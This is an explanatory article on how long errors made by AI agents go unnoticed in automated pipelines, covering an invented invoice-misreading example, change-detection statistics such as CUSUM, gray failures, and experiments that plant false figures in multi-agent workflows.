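# What determines how long agent errors go unnoticed in automated workflows

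## What detection latency means and how it is counted

Detection latency is the time between something going wrong in a system and a person, or a monitor able to act, recognising it. The idea is old in computer operations, and accountants have a similar one for misstatements that remain in the books until an audit. AI agents have made it more important. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Companies link agents and ordinary software into pipelines, where each automated step uses the previous step's output. A mistake early in the pipeline (upstream) can then pass through many later steps (downstream) before anything exposes it.

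### An invented example

In this invented example, a company that buys packaging abroad uses an agent to read its invoices. On Monday 2 March 2026, a supplier in Osaka switches to a new layout that moves the yen sign from beside the total to the page header. The agent reads ¥48,000, worth about $320, as $48,000. A second step posts the figure to the ledger that evening. A third step compiles a spending report every Friday and sends an alert if any category runs more than $150,000 above its usual level for the month. The supplier bills weekly, so the agent repeats the mistake every Monday.

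The report of 6 March shows packaging almost $48,000 over its usual level, which is not unusual for a company this size. By Friday 27 March, four misread invoices have pushed the excess past $190,000, and the alert goes to the mailbox of an employee who left in February. The payment step holds every amount above $25,000 for a signature and sends its requests to the same mailbox. The first invoice falls due on 1 April. On 8 April the supplier writes to complain that it is unpaid, and a clerk opens the original invoice and sees the yen sign. By 14 April the clerk has corrected six ledger entries and an engineer has changed the agent's instructions.

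Onset, the first wrong output or action, is on 2 March. The first visible symptom is in the 6 March report, where someone looking at the right line could have seen an effect. Detection is on 8 April, so the latency, from onset to detection, is 37 days. Repair takes another six days, which are not counted in the latency.

The alert of 27 March was not detection, because nobody read it and the monitor could not stop anything. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour as it unfolds and can either halt it or call in a person. It also lists financial transactions among the actions that nobody can easily undo. The company was lucky here, because with a signature limit of $50,000 the payment step would have sent the money, and an overpaid supplier would have had less reason to write.

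### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies when people can justifiably rely on a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

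In the invoice case, the fault is the agent's dependence on a currency sign beside the total. It stayed dormant while every supplier printed one there. The error is the record "48,000 US dollars", and the agent fails when it delivers that record to the posting step. For the posting step, this failure is an external fault that causes an error in its own state, and the same sequence can repeat at each later step. Some errors never get that far, because something may overwrite the wrong value before any step uses it, or a later step may never need it.

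Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent while no message or signal indicates its presence. Detection latency as defined above is slightly stricter, because a signal that reaches nobody does not end it.

Writers on agents often use "error" for the wrong step and "failure" for the outcome of the whole run. They also use "silent failure" to mean almost the opposite of what it meant in the older taxonomy. There, a silent system delivers nothing, whereas in the study of agents, output keeps arriving and the automated indicators show no problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term this way, but also counts a few cases in which an alert did arrive but contained no information anyone could act on.

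### Why a later step cannot notice

If the supplier really had billed $48,000, the posting step would have received the same record, with the same supplier, number and currency code. Because its input is the same whether the record is true or false, its output must also be the same, apart from random variation. A more capable model in that step would not change this.

Telling the two cases apart requires a second source that differs between them, such as the invoice image, the purchase order or the supplier's own statement. Such a source is an independent record, meaning that it states the same fact without drawing on the output being checked. The ledger and the spending report are not independent records because both are derived from the agent's reading, so their agreement is not evidence that the reading is correct.

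Past invoices can also give weaker evidence of an error. If earlier ones from this supplier came to about $320, then $48,000 is improbable, though not impossible. A boundary check, which examines an output before the next step may use it, could have held the figure for that reason, but a check of its format alone would have let it through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an integrity check can confirm that an agent's stored item is intact, but the item can still be wrong.

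Software can "trust" its input in a technical sense. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, which may be "even unthinking", and measure it by the extent to which one system lacks means of tolerating another's failures. By this measure, the posting step trusted the agent completely, because the designers had given it no way to tolerate a wrong figure.

### Four parts of the delay

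The 37 days break down into four waits with different causes.

1. **Until the error reaches a point where some check could see it.** This took a few hours, from the agent's reading to the evening posting. Where no such check exists, the wait has no end. Wu, whose agent system had silences of 13 hours to 60 days, describes latency as a measure of "observational distance", the distance between a failure mechanism and the nearest existing observer.
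2. **Until that check runs.** The spending report came out on Friday 6 March, four days after onset.
3. **Until the evidence stands out from normal variation.** This took three more weeks. An alert threshold of $40,000 would have caught the error on 6 March, at the price of more false alarms, alerts raised when nothing is wrong, in ordinary months.
4. **Until someone acts on the alert.** This took twelve days, and it ended only because the supplier complained.

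The split matters because fixing one wait may do little to shorten another. Running the report daily would have moved the alert from 27 March to about 24 March. Redirecting a dead mailbox would have saved up to twelve days.

The supplier's complaint is one discovery channel, meaning a way that an error comes to light. Other channels are automatic checks, audits and reports from outsiders. Several channels usually run at once, each with its own four waits, and the first to finish sets the latency. The supplier had nothing to notice until the invoice fell due on 1 April, and then took a week to write.

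Detection channels can differ a great deal in speed. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter by Martin Check of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, reports that detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did. Adding monitors might not speed up detection tenfold, because the outages that monitoring missed were probably harder to see, and Check calls automatic detection necessary but not sufficient. A latency figure means little unless the channel is reported with it, and Wu argues that every incident report on an agent should record how long the error went unnoticed and who noticed it.

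### Different clocks

Published detection delays often use different start or end points from those defined here. The Azure team measures "time to detect" from when the impact first becomes visible to a customer. If we treat the supplier as the customer, the time to detect would be seven days, starting on 1 April.

GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company's internal handbook, counts time to recovery from the start of customer impact, or from when staff declare the incident if nobody recorded when the impact began. In the invoice case, this fallback would start the count on or after 8 April and leave out the entire detection delay.

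Other measurements continue after the error is noticed. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured how long Linux bugs lasted, from the change that introduced each bug to the change that fixed it, so the figures include the time between noticing a bug and fixing it.

An error's onset is harder to date than its detection because nobody records it when it happens. Investigators reconstruct it from logs, and they can disagree. Wang and colleagues had a language model mark the origin of the error in 88 failed runs for which people had already labelled a "decisive" step. The two steps matched in 45% of runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. The model's origin came earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. They differed partly because the model was looking for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, whereas the human labels marked the step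 whose correction would have prevented it. Either step could count as the onset, and the choice changes the measured latency.

A shared definition helps people label failures consistently. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled each of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). However, both started from the same draft by a language model, which may have raised their agreement.

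Sometimes the records show only that an error began within some interval, such as between two consecutive nightly runs. Epidemiologists have the same problem with dates of infection. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns against using the midpoint, which can bias the estimate, and recommends models that account for the whole interval.

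### The errors nobody has found

The most serious bias comes from errors that are still hidden. A collection of incidents contains only errors that someone has discovered, so it leaves out the ones that take longest to notice. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Epidemiology shows how large the effect can be. A study cited by Charniga and colleagues put the mean incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020 at 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. Covering 99% of cases would take ten days of quarantine under the uncorrected estimate and fourteen under the corrected one. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring truncation can cut the estimated mean by up to half. Growth worsens the bias because most infections are then recent, and recent infections are observed only if symptoms appear quickly. The same bias affects agents when their use is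 growing fast, because most recorded errors will be recent.

Qu's kernel data show the same pattern. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years, but a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years. Qu suggests comparing the share found within one year, which rose from 0% to 69% between those two cohorts. This comparison is fairer but still partly affected, because the 69% is a share of the 2022 bugs found so far and will fall as more are found. The 0% for 2010 is probably an artefact, because the data depend on a tag that names the change a fix corrects, which kernel developers did not adopt until some years after 2010.

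Planted errors, which researchers or operators insert on purpose, avoid the worst of this problem. Whoever plants the errors knows when each one began and can count those that nobody caught. They can then record the latency of an uncaught error as "longer than the test lasted", which is incomplete but much better than leaving the error out of the data.

### Averages and steps

Even complete data would need to be summarized carefully, because a few very long cases dominate the mean. Across about 125,000 kernel bugs, the mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7, and the longest was 20.7 years. Incident durations are similarly skewed. InfoQ, a software news site, reports that 53% of the incidents in the VOID, a public collection of incident reports, ended within two hours, and the rest formed a long tail. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google publication, uses simulation to show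 that mean-time statistics are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". GitLab uses the median, though the metric's name still includes the word "mean". A median reported with the share of errors still hidden after a day, a month and a year is more informative than any single average, because the errors that stay hidden longest often do most of the damage.

Studies of recorded runs measure delay in agent steps because a trajectory, the full record of a run, is divided into steps. A step count shows how much later work depends on a mistake, but measuring how long people relied on it requires elapsed time, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without any message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Those 21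 steps might have taken a few minutes. In a run that Wang and colleagues discuss, 98 actions took 22 minutes, and only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. The invoice error, by contrast, passed through a handful of steps in 37 days.

### What each kind of evidence measures

The evidence on agent errors comes from several fields, and each has its own way of fixing the onset and its own gap.

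| Evidence | Source of the onset | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | Assumption | Expected delay under given checks and noise | Only as good as the assumptions |
| Planted-error experiments | Known exactly | Share caught, and how far the rest travel | Artificial errors, short tests |
| Recorded agent runs | Reconstruction from the trajectory | Steps from error to first sign | Little about clock time or human response |
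| Agent systems in use and published incidents | Reconstruction from logs | Hours to months, and the discovery channel | Hidden and unpublished errors |
| Data-quality surveys and cases | Staff estimates or logs | Delay in pipelines, mostly without agents | Uncertain transfer to agents |
| Financial reconciliation (comparing two records of the same transactions) and corrected accounts | Dated transactions | Days to years until a difference comes to light | Errors that both records share |
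| Studies of reviewers and users | Often known, where researchers plant the error | How often people notice | People may look harder in a test |

Only the planted errors have a complete count of misses, and they are the least natural errors in the table. Estimates of how long real agent errors last must therefore rely on errors that someone eventually found, so they are more likely to be too short than too long.

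## How checking intervals, error rates and noise set the delay

If a check can detect an error, simple arithmetic gives the expected delay before it does. This calculation relies on assumptions that real systems often break, but it shows which quantities matter most and gives a baseline to compare with the delays researchers have measured.

### Checks that run on a schedule

Suppose that a check runs every T days and has the same chance p of catching an error each time, whatever happened on earlier runs. Daily reconciliation of two sets of financial records is a check of this kind. The error can begin at any moment between two runs, so the first run comes T/2 later on average. The check needs 1/p runs on average to succeed, which means 1/p − 1 runs after the first, and each of those adds T:

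Mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If a nightly check catches an error half the time, the error goes unnoticed for an average of 1.5 days. With a weekly check, the average is 10.5 days. Running the check twice a day instead of nightly would cut the average from 1.5 days to 0.75. A nightly check that caught every error would cut it to half a day, and after that only more frequent runs can reduce it.

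The average value of p can mislead if some errors are harder to detect than others. Suppose the nightly check has a 90% chance of catching each of half the errors and a 10% chance of catching each of the rest. The average chance is still 50%, but the mean delay is 5.1 days because the harder errors go unnoticed for 9.5 days on average. If the check always catches half of the errors and never catches the rest, the average chance is again 50%, but the mean delay is infinite. A team that plants errors and counts how many the check catches in one run would get about 50% in all three situations, so it should also rerun the check on the missed errors.

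### Reviewing a sample

Many teams ask people to review a small random share of an agent's output. Say the agent produces five wrong items a day, and reviewers look at 2% of all items and recognise half of the wrong ones they see. They catch 5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05 wrong items a day, so the first catch takes 20 days on average. By then the agent has produced about 100 wrong items. The wait varies a lot, with a 37% chance of no catch within 20 days and a 5% chance of none within 60.

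How long a review takes to catch an error depends on the number of errors as well as the share of items reviewed. The invoice agent in the earlier example made one mistake a week, so the same 2% review would take 100 weeks on average to catch one. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, expensive errors. Even after a reviewer finds a wrong item, the problem will continue if they correct it without realising that there are others like it.

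### Watching a failure rate

Agents fail some of the time even when nothing has changed, so a single failure is often weak evidence of a change. The operator has to judge whether the failure rate has risen. Quickest change detection is the statistical theory of how to detect such a change with the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

The theory grew out of factory quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. Because the chart ignores earlier measurements, it can be very slow to catch a small change. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence over time, in a procedure that statisticians call CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It works as follows:

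1. Describe how likely each outcome is in normal operation (f₀) and after the change (f₁).
2. Give each new outcome x a score, ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]. The score is positive if the outcome is more likely after the change, and negative if it is less likely.
3. Add the score to a running total S, and set the total to zero if it would fall below zero: Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]).
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

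Without the reset in step 3, months of good results would build up a large negative balance, and new failures would have to cancel it before they could trigger anything.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible trade-off. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Lorden judged each rule by its worst case, in which the change comes at the least favourable moment after the least favourable data. By this standard, no rule beats CUSUM in the limit where false alarms become very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal even outside that limit. Both results assume independent outcomes and an operator who knows both f₀ and f₁.

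The expected delay, counted in outcomes, is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount of evidence each outcome adds to the total after the change. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, which measures how easily the two can be told apart from their outcomes.

The threshold h depends on the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Setting h to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ outcomes between false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same result to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough.

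### A worked example

An agent normally fails 2% of its tasks, and its operators want to know if the rate rises to 4%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total. A success is slightly less likely (96% against 98%), so each one subtracts 0.02, and it takes about 33 successes to offset one failure. The total keeps falling back to zero when failures come once in 50 tasks, but climbs by an average of 0.0079 per task when they come once in 25.

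To average no more than one false alarm per 10,000 outcomes, the operators set the threshold at ln 10,000, or 9.2. Detection then takes about 1,160 outcomes (9.2 divided by 0.0079). If the failure rate jumps to 20% and the operators have tuned CUSUM for that rate, each failure adds 2.3, so four failures in a row are enough for an alarm. Detection then takes about 31 outcomes.

These must be labelled outcomes, meaning that someone has established whether each task succeeded. The last column below assumes 20 labels a day, as if reviewers checked 2% of 1,000 daily tasks.

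| Failure rate rises from 2% to | Average evidence per outcome | Labelled outcomes to detection | Days at 20 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,160 | 208 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,160 | 58 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 31 | 1.5 |

When the rise in the error rate is small, halving it nearly quadruples the delay. Cutting false alarms from one per 10,000 outcomes to one per million has a much smaller effect. It raises the threshold from 9.2 to 13.8, which makes the delay 50% longer.

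The figures for small rises are cautious, because a threshold of ln γ guarantees only a minimum interval between false alarms, and the true interval can be far longer. For the rise to 4%, it is more than a million outcomes by a standard approximation. If operators lowered the threshold until false alarms actually came once per 10,000 outcomes, they would detect that rise after roughly 400 outcomes and the rise to 20% after about 20.

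Choosing the wrong f₁ can do more harm. If operators tune CUSUM for a jump to 20% and the rate rises only to 4%, the total still tends to fall by 0.10 per outcome, and an alarm comes only by chance. Tuning for 4% when the rate jumps to 20% delays detection to about 75 outcomes instead of 31, so it makes sense to tune for the smallest rise worth catching.

### Checks that share a source

When p is zero, the formula for periodic checks gives no finite delay. This happens whenever a second check uses the same wrong source as the first, and running it more often makes no difference. In the invoice case, a nightly comparison of the ledger with the spending report would have shown a match every night, since both came from the agent's reading. If two checks each catch half of all errors, running both leaves a quarter of the errors undetected when the checks are independent, but half when they miss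 the same errors, however many times they run.

CUSUM has the same limit. If the monitored outcomes look the same before and after the change, the divergence is zero and the total never rises. *E-valuator* (2025) tests at each step whether an agent's run is heading for a wrong answer, using scores from a separate verifier. Those scores carry no information if their distribution is the same in successful and failed runs.

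A check can also lose its independence without anyone knowing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a chain of agents in which a lightweight check relies on a tool that sometimes degrades. Each agent introduces a new error with chance g, and the check catches an inherited error with chance ρ. In a long chain, the share of wrong outputs settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ). With g at 5%, that share is 9.5% if the check catches half of inherited errors, and 51% if the tool degrades and the check catches only 5%. With no check, every output ends up wrong.

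The operator in this model cannot see the tool's condition and must infer it from a noisy warning signal, which appears 2% of the time when the tool is healthy. When the signal appeared in 30% of steps with a degraded tool, the simulated operator took an average of 5.1 steps to become 90% sure that the tool had degraded, compared with 1.0 step when it appeared in 99%. The model's parameters are invented, so these results do not show how often real checks degrade.

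### Gray failure

Large cloud systems had the problem of checks that miss faults well before agent workflows did. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Microsoft's Azure in which virtual machines lost their network connections. The monitor kept recording the machines as healthy because their heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running, reached it through the host computer and did not use the external network. No recovery began until a user reported the fault.

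Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as a case where at least one user observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer detects no problem. They call the underlying difference between what the system and its users observe "differential observability." Repair can start when both detect the problem, and if only the observer detects it, the system may be able to fix itself before users are affected.

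This fits the last week of the invoice case well, when the supplier knew of an unpaid bill and the ledger looked normal, but it fits the first month less well. When neither side observes a problem, the definition counts the system as working or as having at most a minor latent fault. It would count a wrong figure that no user has noticed the same way, although the error may already be doing damage. Gray failure thus covers the detection delay after a user could have raised the alarm, and agent errors can last a long time before that.

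Huang and colleagues describe a storage incident in which access errors rose on the computing side well before the storage side detected anything. The failure later spread across many servers. Passing on the computing side's observations might have given the operators time to act. Huang and colleagues also recommend probes that imitate what users do, though probing too heavily can burden a system that is already struggling.

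### Measured delays in language models and agents

Several studies from 2026 apply these methods to language models. The shortest delays are within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens (word fragments) a model produces between the start of an invented claim and an alarm. The test set held 2,700 answers, and people had marked invented passages in 943 of them. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught less than a third of the invented passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. When Itkin counted each miss as lasting to the end of the answer, the mean delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

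The false-alarm rate was also high. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one in every correct answer, which few users would tolerate. Most of the gap between the detectors' delay and the minimum delay came from weak evidence. The best detector's score captured 0.78 units of evidence per token, out of an estimated 3.5 in the underlying signals. Recalibrating the score could not close the gap, and adding more signals did not help.

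*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied gray failures in a network of six agents that review each other's work. The model behind two of the agents was replaced with a much weaker one, but both agents could still respond normally. The system isolated one after an average of 8.0 tasks and the other after an average of 12.4. The test was easy in one respect, because healthy agents averaged 0.89 in an audit of the reviews, while degraded ones averaged 0.08.

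Chen and colleagues also tried CUSUM on two other pairs of strong and weak models. With one pair it wrongly isolated two of the four healthy agents, and with the other it missed one of the two degraded agents. A detector that compared each agent with its peers on the same kind of task made neither mistake. CUSUM probably failed because review scores vary more for some models than for others, so no single threshold suits them all. Its optimality is of little use to an operator who doesn't know how healthy agents normally score.

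The delays are much longer when the change is subtle. Many companies watch for falling quality with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the judge can change too, for example when its provider updates it. Li's monitor keeps 200 items that people have already scored, and has the judge score one of them again after every five new items. The human scores are independent of the judge, and only a change in the judge can move its scores away from them.

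Li tested the monitor on a dataset of assistant replies and a dataset of summaries. The monitor took a median of 120 items on the replies and 140 on the summaries to detect an artificial shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It took 370 and 205 items to detect a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, and 498 and 555 to detect a real change of model version, which moved average scores by at most 0.07. It caught the version change in all 60 runs on the replies and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, so the median of 555 leaves out the slowest cases.

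Li reports that teams commonly rerun an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. On the same data, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the reply streams in which nothing had changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that a test with a fixed error rate, repeated for long enough, will eventually raise a false alarm even on a perfectly stable model. CUSUM will too, but its threshold controls how long that takes on average. Li's monitor uses a different method, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm on an unchanged judge to 10% in these tests.

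Li also found that when quality fell mildly in only one topic, a monitor that averaged across all topics never detected the drop, even with 30% of items sent to the stronger judge. A monitor that tracked each topic separately did detect it.

### Where the assumptions fail

**Late labels.** The theory counts an outcome only when its label arrives, so if it takes 30 days to learn whether a payment was right, every delay in the table above grows by 30 days. A task may also count as a success until someone complains, which makes recent performance look better than it is. Some failures never get a label. If people notice only half of all failures, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%, and detection takes about 2,350 outcomes instead of 1,160.

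An operator who wants a fast alarm has to decide what to measure before knowing what type of error will occur. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that a measure that matches the coming change detects it quickly, while a poor match may have little or no power to detect it. Watching many measures covers more types of error but weakens the test for each one.

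*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that a detector can have a sound statistical guarantee and still not find errors of meaning. It might raise an alarm when an agent merely becomes wordier, but raise none when the agent misreads currencies while writing in its usual style.

Some errors are too rare for statistical monitoring. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, planned to test a monitor for fabricated results but found only nine hallucinations in 175 ordinary runs. Dubey instead used a fixed rule that checks whether the agent's numbers are grounded in its sources. Such a rule needs no baseline and can catch the first case, but only if somebody anticipated that type of error.

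**Gradual onset.** Standard CUSUM assumes that the failure rate jumps from one level to another and stays there. But a fault may start small and spread, like a routing bug at one AI company that first affected 0.8% of requests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, users, document collections and the model itself among the things that can shift in a deployed system, and it allows for behaviour that keeps changing after the first shift.

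A slow rise in the failure rate takes longer to detect than a sudden jump because its early stages look almost normal. If the rate in the worked example climbs evenly from 2% to 4% over 2,000 outcomes, CUSUM's total does not start to grow on average until the rate passes 2.9%, nearly halfway through the climb. The alarm comes after roughly 2,600 outcomes, more than twice as many as for a sudden jump. At 20 labels a day, that is about 130 days from onset.

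## Experiments that plant errors in agent pipelines

The arithmetic in the last section depends on the chance that a check catches an error. Researchers can measure that chance by planting errors and following them from agent to agent. In most of these experiments, an error's survival depends heavily on whether a later step has independent information to check it against.

### One false figure, four agents

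Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports in *The Hallucination Snowball*. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent after the Researcher sees only the previous agent's text. The questions given to the pipeline came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert answers, of which 140 had figures that could be altered. After the Researcher finished, a script changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

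Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate, wrongly, that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, though costs may not have risen. The Reviewer has no filing to check the report against and approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

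Two detectors checked for the planted errors after each agent ran. One was an LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o, which had to spot suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without access to the filings. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's text before the script altered it. The four agents ran on a smaller model, gpt-4o-mini.

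| Text checked | Caught by LLM judge | Caught by matching program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final text, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) got past both detectors. Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewrite makes an error harder to detect.

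Part of the fall probably happened because some of the wrong figures were no longer in the text. A Writer limited to 500 words has to leave things out. In a later experiment without any checks, Singh and Pawar found that 96.8% of planted errors were still present after the Researcher, 92.2% after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% at the end. If the first pipeline dropped figures at a similar rate, the judge caught about 74% of the errors still present in the Researcher's text, 66% in the Analyst's and 84% in the final report.

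These percentages are rough, because a different model ran the agents in the later experiment and a growth rate calculated from a wrong figure can stay in the report after the figure itself is gone. But they suggest that errors became harder to spot mainly when the Analyst used figures in calculations, and that much of the later fall came from omission.

The judge's results also come without a false-alarm rate. A judge that flagged every number in the report would have scored 100%.

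Both OpenAI models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Singh and Pawar also gave the Researcher's altered text to four other models, whose detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The Qwen model caught 98% of the altered percentages but only 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that jumps by ten points often looks absurd, but a cost figure that is 15% too high can look normal. A stronger model may have learned more about what is normal for Boeing, but it still needs the filing to rule out a plausible number. Singh and Pawar project, but did not test, that the Qwen model would catch 60–65% of the errors in the final report.

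### Checks between agents and a check at the end

The later experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Google's gemini-2.5-flash. One had no checks, one had a matching program after the last agent, and one had the same program at each of the three boundaries between agents.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
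| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment does not support their conclusion that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", because the end check could flag a wrong figure but not correct it. The figure stayed in the report and counted as a surviving error. The end check therefore could not beat the version without checks, and the 2.3-point gap between them is probably due to chance. The boundary checks, by contrast, passed a note with the correction to the next agent.

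So the comparison mixes up when a check happens with whether it can change the text. A fair test would include a final check that can send the report back. Such a check would still have had many detectable errors to catch, since the matching program in the first experiment caught 67.1% of the errors at the last stage.

Early correction probably has an advantage, though this experiment did not isolate it. Someone who corrects the $71.2 billion before the Analyst starts has only that number to change, but in the finished report they would also have to find the 8.3% and the cost headwinds.

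Singh and Pawar also fit a mathematical model to the three boundary checks, which missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. The model multiplies these rates to get an overall escape rate of 10.6%, but 16.2% of errors survived to the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to reformatted numbers that the program failed to match.

But multiplying the escape rates predicts the share of errors that escape all three checks. The actual share was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. It is higher than 16.2% because some errors that no check caught dropped out of the text anyway. The prediction was too low because multiplying the rates assumes the checks are independent, and these mostly caught the same errors. The first check caught about 261 of the 346 errors, and all three together caught 266. The second caught about 179, nearly all of which the first had already flagged.

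A later check could flag the same errors again because they were often still in the Analyst's text. After the first check had flagged three quarters of the errors, 70.2% of all the planted errors remained. The note gave the Analyst the correct figure, but the Analyst often failed to use it.

The 89.3% escape rate at the last boundary is misleading for a similar reason. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that errors are almost unrecoverable once they are part of a narrative. However, the width of their confidence intervals implies that the rate is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of those were still present in the Writer's text. The third check caught roughly 43% of the errors still present, compared with 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Prose seems to make checking harder, but much less than the 89.3% rate suggests.

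The advice to put the first check right after the figures are extracted still looks sensible. The check takes little work at that point because the numbers are still in their original form. The three checks together added about 0.9 seconds to a run, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But Singh and Pawar never tested the first check on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement it would have produced alone.

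The lower quality score is partly an artefact. The score measured internal consistency, not accuracy, so a fluent report about a false number could score well. But the boundary checks also left gaps in some analyses. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong figure disappeared and the next agent did not supply the correct one.

### What the next agent can see

Singh and Pawar's Reviewer had nothing to compare the report with. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters. Four agents worked in sequence on 120 arithmetic word problems, and each normally saw only the previous agent's output. The researchers planted a bogus calculation and a wrong answer in the first agent's output, then gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents.

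When none of the three agents after the fault were given the problem, the pipeline kept 37% of its normal accuracy on Qwen3-14B and 23% on Microsoft's Phi-4. When all three were given it, the pipeline kept about 70% on both models. Nearly all of the gain on Qwen3-14B came from giving the problem to the agent directly after the fault, which added about 60 tokens to a run of roughly 920. To test whether the longer prompts alone were helping, the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, and the pipeline then kept only 22% of its normal accuracy on Qwen3-14B.

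Bu and colleagues also added an inspector agent to find and fix mistakes. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an inspector that could see the problem than with one that could not. On both Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change the outcome of any problem. On Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the accuracy of healthy pipelines by 19 and 13 points, respectively.

When the agents already had the problem, also giving them the output of every earlier agent made no detectable difference to accuracy on three models and lowered it on the fourth. That output contains the planted error, so an agent that reads all of it encounters the error again.

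The four models were small and had their reasoning mode switched off. For three of them, a single call to the model beat the four-agent pipeline even when no fault was planted, so the effect sizes may not carry over to stronger agents. The result still fits the argument about independent records, since the blind inspector had none.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to have found that errors diminished as work passed from one agent to the next. In their chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third. Every agent received the original question and all earlier answers, which could explain why errors faded there but persisted in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. The agents also made these errors unprompted, rather than having them planted.

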